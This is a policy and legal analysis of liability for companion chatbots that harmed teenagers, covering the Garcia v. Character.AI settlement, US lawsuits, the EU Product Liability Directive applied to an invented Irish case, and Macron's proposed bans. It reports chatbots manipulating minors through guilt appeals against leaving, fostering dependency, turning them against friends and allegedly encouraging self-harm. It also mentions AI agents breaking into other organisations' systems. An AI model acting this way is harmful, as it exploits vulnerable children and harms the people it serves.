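On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. The agreement covered Character.AI, both founders and Google, according to Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). On 15 October 2026 the parents dismissed their claims "with prejudice", so they can't bring them again. Moen notes that the terms, including what the defendants paid or promised, are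 not on the court docket.

The defendants contested liability before they settled, and a settlement is not an admission. In a filing attached to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), her lawyers say Shazeer confirmed under oath that he was the speaker in several interviews. In one, he described the founders' attitude as "let's just build this thing and launch as fast as we can". This remark supports her claim that the company hurried, but not the claim that the hurry caused her son's death. Shazeer's lawyers said that Google's safety policies had nothing to do with his decision to leave.

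No jury considered whether the app was defective, whether the company was negligent, or what Google knew. The Florida court also never decided whether it had personal jurisdiction over the two founders, who argued that it did not.

### What Character.AI changed for minors

Character.AI has since removed open-ended chat for users under 18. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of state attorneys general told a court in October 2026 that this was not enough. They said the restriction applies only to users the company correctly identifies as minors, users can get round it, and it doesn't cover a feature called Stories. A journalist who tested the service that month could not reproduce the behaviour alleged in a Kentucky lawsuit (Oberoi, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, 2026). That is mildly encouraging, but it was only one person's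 test.

The states also objected that the change is voluntary, so a new owner could reverse it. A new owner is now likely because Character.AI filed on 12 October 2026 for Chapter 11, a US bankruptcy process that allows a company to keep operating while it looks for a buyer. Investors had valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2023, according to Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The court approved bidding rules on 4 November, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

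The attorneys general want any buyer to restrict minors' open-ended chats, verify users' ages with more than a self-declared birthdate, and remove characters that pose as therapists. Their notice reserves their right to object to a sale but does not impose these conditions.

The bankruptcy also shows why it mattered that Conway kept Google in the case. A family that wins damages from an insolvent start-up may never receive them in full, but Google could pay.

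### Later US lawsuits

Moen found that three other families' suits against Character.AI also ended in settlements and dismissals in October 2026. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company on 8 January 2026, the day after Garcia's settlement became public. No other state attorney general had sued it by mid-October.

Most of the newer cases are against OpenAI. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, a Californian couple allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to take his own life. OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT to direct people to professional help, but acknowledged "moments where our systems did not behave as intended in sensitive situations", according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. This admission is about the product in general, not the couple's son.

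In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. A North Carolina couple is also suing Google, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. They say its Gemini chatbot, on a school-issued Chromebook, drew their 13-year-old daughter into a "life-threatening obsession".

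Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and at least six more states did so on 14 October. The states rely on consumer-protection law, which generally allows them to challenge misleading or unfair conduct without proving that a chatbot caused a particular child's death. That avoids the hardest question in Garcia's case, but a state can win without any family receiving compensation. According to Moen, by 25 October no court had ruled on any of these state suits or found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

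### What a parent can see and what only the company knows

McNamara said parents may be able to read the chat, but Garcia could not read all of her son's chats. She told the Senate in September 2025 that her lawyers had reviewed further statements he made in the minutes before his death, but that she had not seen them because the company claimed they were confidential "trade secrets". A company may have good reason to hide a character's instructions from competitors, but it is hard to see what a competitor would gain from a boy's last messages. Garcia asked Congress to guarantee parents access to their children's data, require safety testing, and protect the state product liability laws on which her case relied.

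A complete chat log would still answer only some of the questions in a case like hers:

| What the family wants to show | What the chat log can show | What the company may also hold |
|---|---|---|
| The child had become dependent | What the child wrote, and how often | Session lengths, and notifications that brought the child back |
| The chatbot missed a warning | The child's message and the reply | Whether a safety system flagged the message, and what staff did |
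| The company knew of the danger | Almost nothing | Test results, complaints and warnings from staff |
| A safer design was possible | Almost nothing | Safeguards that the company considered and rejected |

Session records could also have helped determine causation by showing whether Setzer's use grew before or after his mood declined. They might have supported the company's case instead, which is a good reason for both sides to have them.

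Discovery gave Garcia's lawyers some evidence from the company's side. By August 2025 Shazeer had handed over about 430 documents, and her lawyers later questioned him under oath. The public has seen much less. The published copy of her lawyers' September 2025 filing has gaps where it describes the risks that Shazeer recognised at Google and the protections that the app lacked. The parties settled four months before the discovery deadline, so no trial made this evidence public.

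State authorities can obtain records that a single family would struggle to get. The attorneys general, citing Kentucky's complaint, said the company's records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, including more than 2.1 million with a declared age under 18. But parts of Kentucky's complaint remained redacted until October 2026, nine months after the state filed it. Oberoi reports that the unredacted version describes conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users to starve or harm themselves.

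Bot Mutiny reports that the attorneys general want all users to be able to delete their data before any sale of Character.AI. This would protect teenagers who told a chatbot things they would never tell a stranger. But if a family learns only later that a chatbot harmed their child, the deleted chats may have been their best evidence.

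## What a European family could claim in court

A European family in Megan Garcia's position would sue in a national court, under both national and EU law. Showing that the company had broken a regulation would not be enough, because a fine for breaching Article 14 of the KIDS Act would not go to the family.

To win compensation, a claimant normally has to prove that the company was at fault or its product was defective, that she suffered a kind of damage the law recognises, and that the fault or defect caused the damage. A regulatory breach can help prove fault or a defect, but it helps much less with damage and causation, because the same chatbot may have sent 100,000 children pleas to keep chatting and made only a few of them ill.

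Some EU laws, such as the GDPR (Article 82) and the DSA (Article 54), include their own right to compensation, but claimants still have to prove that the breach harmed them. The AI Act does not, so a family harmed by a breach of it has to claim under another law.

Fault concerns how the company behaved, so a company that tested its chatbot carefully may not be at fault even if the chatbot harms children. The chatbot may still be defective, because a defect concerns the product itself.

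### What the AI Liability Directive would have changed

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have made claims based on fault easier to prove in two ways. First, a court could have ordered the provider of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence. If the provider refused, the court would have presumed that the provider had breached its duty of care. Second, once a claimant had proved that a company broke a rule meant to prevent the damage in question, a court could have presumed that the breach influenced what the AI system did.

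Neither change would have helped much in a case about a companion chatbot. The disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, and companion apps don't generally count as high-risk, which is why the AI Accountability Lab wants to reclassify them. The presumption covered only the link between the company's fault and the chatbot's words, and for systems that weren't high-risk, it applied only if the court thought that link would be excessively difficult to prove. The family would still have had to prove that those words made their child ill, which is usually the hardest part.

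The Commission announced the withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, saying that it did not foresee agreement on the proposal and would assess whether to make another or choose a different approach. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the decision to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive, and both explanations may be true.

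The Commission has shown little sign of changing its mind. In October 2026, it defended the withdrawal after MEPs called for the directive's revival (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). That month, Commissioner Virkkunen repeatedly said that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous AI agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). She was talking about preventing harm, and even if she is right, the Act doesn't provide compensation for people who are harmed anyway.

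### What the Product Liability Directive covers

The EU has adopted a different law that does compensate people, the Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024). It replaces a 1985 directive and makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if nobody was careless.

Software now counts as a product, whether users install it or use it online, and whether or not they pay for it. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its own name on software somebody else built.

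The directive covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Its recitals describe this as certified damage that affects a person's general health and could require treatment. Diagnosed depression should qualify, but emotional dependency without a diagnosis probably would not, even if a child had lost all her friends. An invasion of privacy is not enough by itself.

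A successful claimant can recover medical costs, lost income and, if national law allows it, compensation for pain and suffering. If a child dies, whoever inherits the child's claim can bring it. A company can't limit this liability by contract, including through its terms and conditions.

A family normally has three years to sue, starting when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. For children, Irish law generally doesn't start the clock on such deadlines until they turn 18. The right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

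If a chatbot company is based outside the EU, as many are, the family can also sue the product's importer or the company's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the directive makes firms that store, pack and dispatch goods liable, but this is little use for an app, which isn't physically shipped. A family might argue that the app store is a distributor, though it is uncertain whether a court would agree. Distributors are liable if the family can't identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month.

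#### Is a chatbot's reply part of the product?

The directive covers software but not information, and a companion chatbot is software that produces text. In *KRONE-Verlag*, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader who was injured after following inaccurate health advice in a newspaper. The court held that product liability applied to the printed newspaper but not to the advice. According to Verfassungsblog's *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens* (2025), it is uncertain whether courts will treat a chatbot's output as a separate information service or as a core function of the software.

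The answer may depend on what the chatbot did. A dangerous diet plan from ChatGPT looks rather like the bad advice in the newspaper. If a chatbot tells a child "I'll be lonely without you" when she tries to leave, it gives her no information to act on, and her complaint would be about the app's behaviour. The recitals also support treating that behaviour as part of the product. They describe software as capable of causing damage when it runs, and state that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected harmful behaviour. A family would therefore do better to build its case on a pattern of such messages than on a single one, much as Garcia's lawyers concentrated on design.

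### From which date, and in which countries?

The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the old directive covers only products released before that date, so neither would have covered a product released on the 9th. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026.

The date matters because Replika, Character.AI and ChatGPT were all available long before it. The old directive, which was much less clear about whether software counted as a product, still applies to older products. However, an existing app legally becomes a new product when its maker substantially modifies it. Under the new directive's fallback test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the company's original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. Adding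 a romantic mode to a homework helper might qualify, but fixing a login error would not. The first European cases about well-known chatbots may therefore begin with a dispute over whether an update was a substantial modification.

Member states also have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were far behind that summer. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), from a law firm that tracks their progress, gave this picture less than four months before the deadline:

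| Stage in late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, but no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

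Germany's parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the new rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but the government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

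In May, the law firm A&L Goodbody reported in *EU revised Product Liability Directive* (2026) that the Irish government had said it would meet the deadline. The existing Irish law, the Liability for Defective Products Act 1991, still applies to products released before 9 December, according to Arthur Cox's *Evolving product liability and safety landscape*.

Families can be worse off if their government is late in turning a directive into national law, because until then they generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. In the meantime, an Irish family could ask the court to interpret existing Irish law in line with the directive, as far as the Irish law's wording allows. If that failed, they might be able to sue the state for damages for missing the deadline, but that would mean a second difficult lawsuit.

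### A 14-year-old in Ireland

In this invented case, Aoife is 14 and lives in Cork. In March 2027 she starts using a companion app first released that January. Ireland has written the directive into its law by then. She talks to the same character for about two hours a night. When she says goodnight, it tells her it will be lonely, and when she complains about her friends, it agrees that they don't deserve her. By June she has left her hockey team. In September a psychiatrist diagnoses depression, and her parents pay for therapy.

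Under product liability, Aoife's diagnosis and the therapy bills are enough to show damage. Julia Smakman of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who worked through a similar case for the think tank CEPA, calls the need for a medically recognised illness a high bar. Aoife meets that requirement, but a girl who had only become withdrawn and miserable might not.

To show a defect, the family has to prove that the app was less safe than the public can expect. A court would consider how the company presented the app, how people would foreseeably use it, and the needs of its intended users. Most people would probably expect an app not to make its teenage users feel guilty about going to bed or turn them against their friends.

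The family could point to the wellness app Flourish, which let users leave without pressure, to show that a safer design is possible. But a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the family would still have to persuade the court that people can expect this level of safety from every companion app. Smakman points out that there are decades of standards and case law for aircraft but very little for chatbots.

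#### Getting the company's evidence

Aoife's chat log, her diagnosis and the dates should be enough to make her claim plausible. If they are, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as long as the request is necessary and proportionate. The family could ask how often the character made guilt appeals, what complaints the company had received, and whether it had considered a safer version. The company can't withhold a document simply by calling it a trade secret, but the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read the document.

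A company's own records can contain useful evidence. In the *Raine* lawsuit, OpenAI's logs recorded 213 mentions of suicide in one teenager's conversations with ChatGPT, according to Verfassungsblog. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The company may also have to organise scattered records into a document the family can understand.

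However, the court can only order the company to hand over evidence it has. If the company never tested how its characters behave after six weeks, it has no results to disclose, and the directive doesn't oblige it to run new tests for the family. The family's own expert could test the app, but might find a newer version that behaves better. This is another reason for the law to require tests over weeks of conversation, as Cifrová Ostrihoňová wants, and to make companies keep the results.

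The court can also order Aoife to hand over relevant material, such as medical notes, school records or messages to her friends, if the company shows that it needs the evidence for its defence. A teenager may find this as painful as the original conversations, and some families will decide not to sue because of it.

#### Proving that the app caused the depression

Causation is likely to be the hardest part to prove, because depression is also common among teenagers who have never used a companion app, and Aoife may have turned to the chatbot because she was already unhappy.

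A court presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. Under the recitals, courts should judge what is typical mainly from similar cases. A burn is typical of an exploding battery, but courts have no comparable record linking depression to clinging chatbots, so this presumption would probably not help Aoife yet.

Another presumption may help Aoife more. It applies if, even after disclosure, she would find it excessively difficult to prove causation, particularly for technical or scientific reasons. She would then only have to show that the defect is a likely cause of her illness, and her lawyers would not have to explain how the language model works. The recitals mention machine learning as a possible source of difficulty, and also the link between a medicine and a later illness, which resembles her problem.

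Smakman writes that in a complex case the judge may require the company to prove that it is not liable. The directive is less favourable to claimants, because Aoife has to show that causation is likely before the company has to rebut it. This could still be a big improvement for claimants in countries where courts normally demand a high degree of probability. Irish civil courts already ask whether something is more likely than not, so it is unclear how much lower "likely" is for her. How much the directive helps could also vary between countries for other reasons. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties", and courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

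Surveys won't prove her case. In the French survey, 50% of regular companion users reported frequent negative emotions, against 38% of all the teenagers. Suppose that companions caused the whole difference, which the survey can't show. Out of every 100 regular users, 50 would have frequent negative emotions, and 38 of them would have had these anyway. The share due to the app would be

(50 − 38) / 50 = 24%.

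That figure is rough, and negative emotions are not depression, but it illustrates the difficulty. If Aoife had only statistics, companion users would need at least twice the normal risk of depression before the app became the more likely explanation for any one user's depression.

She needs evidence about herself. It would help if her teachers remembered her as cheerful in February, if her mood fell as her hours on the app rose, and if she had written to the character that she cancelled plans because it sounded sad. It would hurt her case if she had seen a counsellor about low mood in January. Compensation isn't reduced because a third party contributed to the damage, so if classmates had also bullied her that spring, the company would still owe her the same amount, provided that the defect was also a cause.

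#### How the company could defend itself

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. The company's own knowledge doesn't matter. A chatbot maker would struggle to use this defence over guilt appeals, because De Freitas and colleagues published experiments on such appeals in 2025. It might do better with a danger that no researcher has described. Member states can restrict the defence, and Finland intends to keep excluding it, according to Reed Smith.

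Manufacturers can also normally argue that a defect probably appeared after they released the product. This defence doesn't work for software they still control, including updates. If an update in May made Aoife's character more possessive, the company would be responsible for it.

A company is also not liable if the defect results from complying with the law. This defence could matter if the KIDS Act passes with its limits on chatbot memory. Suppose a chatbot missed a suicide warning because it had not kept what a child said on Monday. The company could argue that the law barred it from keeping the message. The family could reply that the act's safety exception allowed the company to keep it.

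#### Claiming in negligence

The family could also sue for negligence under Irish law, because the directive leaves such claims intact. They would have to show that the company owed Aoife a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her a recognised psychiatric illness. They could bring both claims in the same case.

Negligence would be easier to prove if the company's records showed misconduct, for example that its head of product had rejected a fix for guilt appeals because the fix shortened sessions. Such records would help a product liability claim but would not be necessary. Irish courts already order parties to disclose relevant documents, so the AI Liability Directive's rules on evidence would probably have changed less in Ireland than in countries where courts rarely order disclosure.

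A negligence claim doesn't depend on when the company released its app, so it might be the only realistic option for a family whose child used a chatbot from 2024. But the family would have to prove causation without the directive's presumptions.

| What the family has to establish | Product liability | Negligence | What a KIDS Act breach would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's responsibility | The app was less safe than the public can expect | The company failed to take reasonable care | Possibly a presumption of defect, and good evidence of carelessness |
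| Damage | A medically recognised illness | A recognised psychiatric illness | Nothing |
| Causation | The defect caused the illness, with a possible presumption | The carelessness caused the illness, with no such presumption | Very little |
| Access to evidence | Disclosure once the claim is plausible | Ordinary Irish disclosure | A risk evaluation that the company would have had to carry out |

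### What a KIDS Act breach would add

The KIDS Act would probably come too late for Aoife. But suppose Article 14's rule on emotional dependency had applied from the start and the app had broken it.

Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage the person suffered. The company could argue that Article 14 regulates how an online service behaves and is not a product safety requirement. It could also argue that the rule exists to prevent dependency, while Aoife is claiming for depression.

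Neither objection is very convincing. Lawmakers presumably want to prevent emotional dependency largely because it can harm a child's health. They could remove the doubt by stating in a recital to the KIDS Act that Article 14 is meant to protect children's mental health. The second objection would be stronger if the company had broken only the rule on memory, which is partly about privacy.

A breach would not show that the app made Aoife ill. If the authority had fined the company after a thorough investigation, her lawyers could use the authority's findings about the design, but they would still need the evidence about her own life. Her case would be stronger if the final act gave children their own right to compensation, but she would probably still have to prove causation, as under the GDPR.

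### Other companies, other users and the child's own conduct

**Another user wrote the character.** Suppose a 19-year-old in Spain created a jealous boyfriend character and shared it on the app for free. He is an unlikely defendant, because he did not supply a product as a business and probably has little money. The company could say that it merely hosted his text, and the DSA protects companies that store users' illegal content without knowing about it. But the company's software wrote the replies that Aoife received. If the app was defective because it let a jealous character pressure a child, the other user's contribution would not reduce the company's liability.

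Its position would be weaker still if it had recommended the character to her. Under the directive, a manufacturer is responsible for a component if it authorises the component's integration, but making integration technically possible is not enough to count as authorising it. A court would first have to accept that a character description is a component and not just information.

If the app's maker used another company's model and that model is defective, the family can claim the full amount from either company. The two companies can then argue over who pays what. This protects the family if the app's maker can't pay.

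The model supplier can avoid liability if it proves that the fault lay in the app's design or in the app maker's instructions. If the same model ends conversations politely in every other app, but this app instructs it to keep users talking no matter what, the supplier should not be liable. If the model presses users to stay without any such instruction, both companies may be liable. The app maker alone would also be liable if it had used an open-source model that volunteers released outside any business, because the directive does not apply to those volunteers. In negligence, Aoife would have to prove that each company she sued was careless.

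**Aoife lied about her age.** Suppose the app is for adults and she entered a false date of birth. The directive allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. But foreseeable use includes foreseeable misuse, and the recitals mention the behaviour of children. They also state that a warning can't make a defective product safe. Some 11- and 12-year-olds already use AI companions that are officially closed to them, so a company can reasonably be expected to foresee that a 14-year-old might enter a false date of birth.

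The company would have a better argument if she had used her older sister's passport to pass a serious age check. Even then, denying her all compensation would seem harsh, because she lied to use the app and had no reason to expect that it would make her ill.

**Her parents knew about the app.** A company may say that they should have stopped her. Under the directive, a third party's fault does not reduce an injured person's compensation. The exception covers people for whom the injured person is responsible, and a child isn't responsible for her parents, so their carelessness should not reduce Aoife's own claim. But the company might ask an Irish court to make the parents contribute to the compensation, which could leave the family with less money overall. The company could also raise the parents' conduct if they claimed for their own losses.

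### Does Europe need a new liability law?

Lagodinsky and Vogelezang argue that chatbots create relationships that are human on only one side, and that Europe has no agreed rules on who is responsible when such a relationship causes harm. Under their proposed "conversational liability", providers would have to anticipate, prevent and answer for foreseeable harm, with a stricter duty towards minors and people in crisis. The law would also set out how to divide responsibility between developers and the companies that deploy their models, and it would take the victim's own share of responsibility into account. They want the EU to bring back the AI Liability Directive, at least for chatbots.

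The Product Liability Directive, which Renew Europe does not mention, would give Aoife a real claim, so the group goes too far when it writes that harm from a chatbot "falls into a legal vacuum". But it is right that families face great uncertainty. Aoife's parents would have to pay lawyers and experts to find out whether a character's pleading counts as part of a product, and they might lose after several years. An explicit duty of care in EU law would settle that question for every family.

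The principle of shared responsibility could leave children worse off. Courts can already reduce compensation when a victim was at fault. If a new law encouraged them to consider a child's share of responsibility, companies would point to every night she chose to log in, even though dependency makes it hard for her to stop. If lawmakers adopt the proposal, they should limit this principle for minors or leave it out.

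Sciences Po and BEUC reached a similar conclusion after students tested three chatbots. They recommend common European liability rules for AI that ease the burden of proof and cover psychological damage, and stronger collective claims. The Product Liability Directive already does part of this, but it doesn't cover psychological harm without a diagnosis. There is reason to be cautious about adding such harm, because many teenagers are sad after losing something they liked, and few of them need legal compensation. Collective claims would let families share the cost of experts, though the causes of illness would still differ from child to child.

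On the other side, the Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari, who led the Parliament's work on the AI omnibus with McNamara, says the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, Stanciuc reports. This is a weak answer on compensation. A better argument is that courts should have a chance to apply the Product Liability Directive, which is only just taking effect, before the EU adds another law. A new law could create overlapping claims and raise costs for small companies without helping families prove causation. The Commission has to evaluate the directive by December 2030, which would be a natural time to fill any gaps, but a law written after that would do little for a child harmed in 2027.

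Reviving the 2022 proposal unchanged would do little for someone like Aoife. Lawmakers could help her more by making clear that a chatbot's replies are part of the product and by requiring companies to keep records of long-term tests. They could also consider having courts presume that a chatbot caused a child's illness if the child became ill after using it heavily and the chatbot broke Article 14. The company could rebut this presumption with evidence of another cause. Some companies would still pay for illnesses they did not cause, so this is a harder choice than the other two.

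The current political debate is mostly about other dangers. In October, socialist and Green MEPs called for new liability rules after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that covers the testing and development of AI. The centre-right is divided. In Jahangir's interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute named the German conservative Axel Voss among the MEPs who see gaps in the law. Even if a law written mainly for hacking by AI agents protected businesses well, it might not help a teenager prove that a chatbot caused her depression.

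Renew Europe did not take a side in its November statement. McNamara's demand that companies explain their tests would help claimants under the existing directive by giving them something to ask for in court. He and Cifrová Ostrihoňová could support that without supporting a new liability law. Only the Commission can propose such a law, but MEPs could use the negotiations on the KIDS Act to secure a right to compensation in that act.

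## Macron's call for bans compared with Renew Europe's approach

Emmanuel Macron wants to stop some uses of AI before they harm children, whereas a court can compensate a family only after a chatbot has done harm. On 9 November 2026, the day before Renew Europe's seminar, he told the French business daily *Les Echos* that if "certain uses of AI" put children at risk, "then it must be banned". Hürriyet Daily News published the news agency AFP's report on the interview as *Macron wants AI ban wherever it threatens children*.

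### What Macron proposed

*Macron veut interdire l'IA aux enfants en cas de risque* (2026), an article by the Swiss broadcaster La Télé, quotes Macron as saying that AI shouldn't be the "Wild West" and that the present system had to change, to the point of a ban if it was bad. He added that the idea was not to reject these innovations. His remarks are more measured than the headline, which suggests a ban on AI for children. He seems to regard a ban as the last step, after attempts to improve a product have failed.

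Macron didn't name any product or use he would ban, as EconoTimes' *Macron Urges Bans on AI Uses That Put Children at Risk* (2026) points out. He could have meant Replika, a chatbot pleading with a child at bedtime, or a ten-year-old using ChatGPT.

Macron was more specific about checks. He said companies would accept "the principle of a pre-audit and pre-certification" before making models available to children. In September he had gone further, saying that AI should first be "tested, evaluated and therefore authorized". He also promised to push for European regulation and to urge the United States and Canada to follow.

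### What the French experts recommended

The next day, Macron received a report called "Protect without preventing" from a commission of nine independent experts, according to the Élysée's *Remise du rapport de la Commission d'experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026). The government had requested the report in February from the Council on AI and Digital Technology, a French advisory body. Two psychiatrists and an AI researcher led the commission, which held 55 hearings.

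The commission's 18 recommendations include strict limits, from the design stage, on excessive flattery and on making AI seem too human, according to Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026). The commission also wants experts from several fields to evaluate the risks of consumer generative AI before companies can release it. It recommends teaching children about AI from an early age.

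EconoTimes reports that the council's director, Arthur Barichard, told *Le Monde* that the expert rapporteurs couldn't agree on whether to propose banning AI assistants. Macron called for bans the evening before he received their report. Their disagreement doesn't prove him wrong, since it may have been only about how wide a ban should be, but he can't cite them as having settled the matter.

The commission's position on responsibility is close to Renew Europe's. *Protéger sans empêcher*, by the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, states that the burden of protection should not fall on users or the people around them. The full report, on the Élysée website, also argues that existing law covers these vulnerabilities only partly and poorly.

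### What companies signed in Paris

Later on 10 November, AI companies signed a charter on children's safety at the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. The charter came from a coalition that France, Spain and Kenya had launched in July with 18 states and several UN agencies, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026). Macron's office had named OpenAI and Anthropic as participants. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* confirms that the company signed.

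Before the signing, AFP reported that the companies would commit to independent evaluations of generative AI "placed on the market" and to giving access to their models' data. Evaluating a product already on the market isn't a check before release, so even the commitments AFP described fell short of the pre-certification Macron had announced.

Le Courrier de France's *Enfants et IA : la « pré-certification » annoncée n'est pas dans la charte* (2026) reports that the word "certification" doesn't appear in the charter, and that companies do their own testing before release, "where relevant". Le Courrier is written entirely by an AI, so it is a weak source on its own, but other descriptions of the charter fit its account. The headings in the Élysée's *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026) cover common principles, independent research, evaluation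 methods and the communication of results. OpenAI likewise describes shared principles and a research programme, and doesn't mention a certificate that a company would need before a release.

The research part of the charter could still be valuable, because research teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive results too. This addresses one problem with companies testing their own chatbots, which is that nobody outside hears about the tests that went badly. At the forum, OpenAI committed $2 million to the coalition's research network. In its announcement on 12 November, it said it looked forward to engaging with European policymakers on the KIDS Act.

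EconoTimes describes the coalition's commitments as voluntary. The charter doesn't fine companies that ignore them, and it doesn't bind companion apps that never signed. The one possible legal consequence comes from EU consumer law, which treats it as misleading for a company to advertise that it is bound by a code of conduct and then break a firm, verifiable commitment in it. A promise to test "where relevant" is probably too vague to count as such a commitment.

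The charter is easy to confuse with other texts from the same two days. Macron also promoted a Paris Call for AI Safety, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French safety group, said the call was too weak. The Paris Peace Forum's *Children First Declaration* (2026) is mostly about children's survival, food, health and education, and mentions digital environments only as one concern among many.

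### Does the argument for a ban hold up?

Macron's premises are that some uses of AI put children's mental health at risk and that lawmakers must ban any use that does. If both are true, lawmakers must ban those uses, but each premise needs more detail than he gave.

The second premise is too strong if "a risk" means any risk. A boy who asks ChatGPT for help with an essay might become lazy or get bad advice, and he might get hurt riding a bicycle, but few people would ban either. So the premise has to mean a serious risk that milder measures can't reduce enough. Macron's remark about changing the system before banning it fits this reading.

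Existing and proposed EU rules use more precise thresholds. The AI Act's ban on exploiting a child's age applies only when the exploitation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, while Article 14 of the KIDS Act would require only that features are likely to create emotional dependency. Lawmakers carrying out Macron's idea would have to choose a threshold like these, and a lower threshold would ban more uses that are harmless.

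The evidence for the first premise supports banning particular features better than it supports banning companion apps altogether. There is good experimental evidence that guilt appeals and curiosity hooks keep adults chatting after they have said goodbye, and some evidence that relationship-seeking AI increases distress at separation. The evidence that companion apps as a whole make children ill is much weaker, because the surveys can't show whether chatbots make children unhappy or unhappy children seek out chatbots.

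Macron also mentioned risks to children's brains. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique cites a 55% reduction in "cognitive amplitude" when people use chatbots for writing, which it attributes to researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Le Courrier de France explains that this figure describes a difference in signals between brain regions, measured with electrodes while 54 people in Boston wrote short essays. It is the largest difference between two groups, all the participants were adults, and the researchers reject the word "damage". The study is a reason to investigate further how children learn with AI, but it can't justify a ban on the grounds that chatbots harm children's brains.

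The council also writes that 92% of adolescents admit to spending more time on these tools than they would like. That figure counts anyone who said this about at least one of several tools, and Le Courrier notes that the experts' report doesn't treat it as a clinical indicator. The short summaries that politicians are likely to read are more alarming than the research behind them.

#### Who has to prove what

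Macron's interview contains two rules that put the burden of proof on different parties. Under a ban on risky uses, an authority normally has to show the risk, and the company can sell its chatbot in the meantime. If the company needs a certificate first, it has to show that the chatbot is safe before children can use it.

This matters a great deal when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose a new companion app comes out and nobody knows how six months of use affects a 13-year-old. The app stays on sale under the first rule, because the authority can't prove that it is harmful, but is kept off the market under the second, because the company can't prove that it is safe.

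EU courts leave lawmakers some room between these extremes. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the court now called the General Court upheld an EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although scientists were still unsure of the danger to people. But it held that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough to justify a ban. The experiments on goodbyes probably show more than a hypothetical risk from manipulative features, but a ban on every chatbot that remembers a child's name would be harder to defend.

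The plan for advance approval also has a gap. EconoTimes reports that the coalition wants to phase it in for AI systems designed to benefit children. ChatGPT is a general product, and many companion apps are officially for adults or older teenagers. If approval covers only products designed for children, a company could avoid it by saying its chatbot isn't meant for children. The KIDS Act avoids this problem because its duties apply to any companion or general chatbot that minors can use.

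### Banning a product, a feature or access below an age

People who argue about "banning AI for children" may have quite different laws in mind:

| What the law bans | Example | What a 14-year-old could still use | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product | Nobody may offer a certain companion app in the EU | Other chatbots, including ChatGPT | Adults lose the app too, and its maker may relaunch it under another name |
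| A feature | A chatbot may not plead with a child to stay | The same chatbot without the pleading | Someone has to define the behaviour and detect it |
| Access below an age | Nobody under 16 may use AI companions | General chatbots, if the law doesn't count them as companions | Companies have to check ages, and protection stops at 16 |

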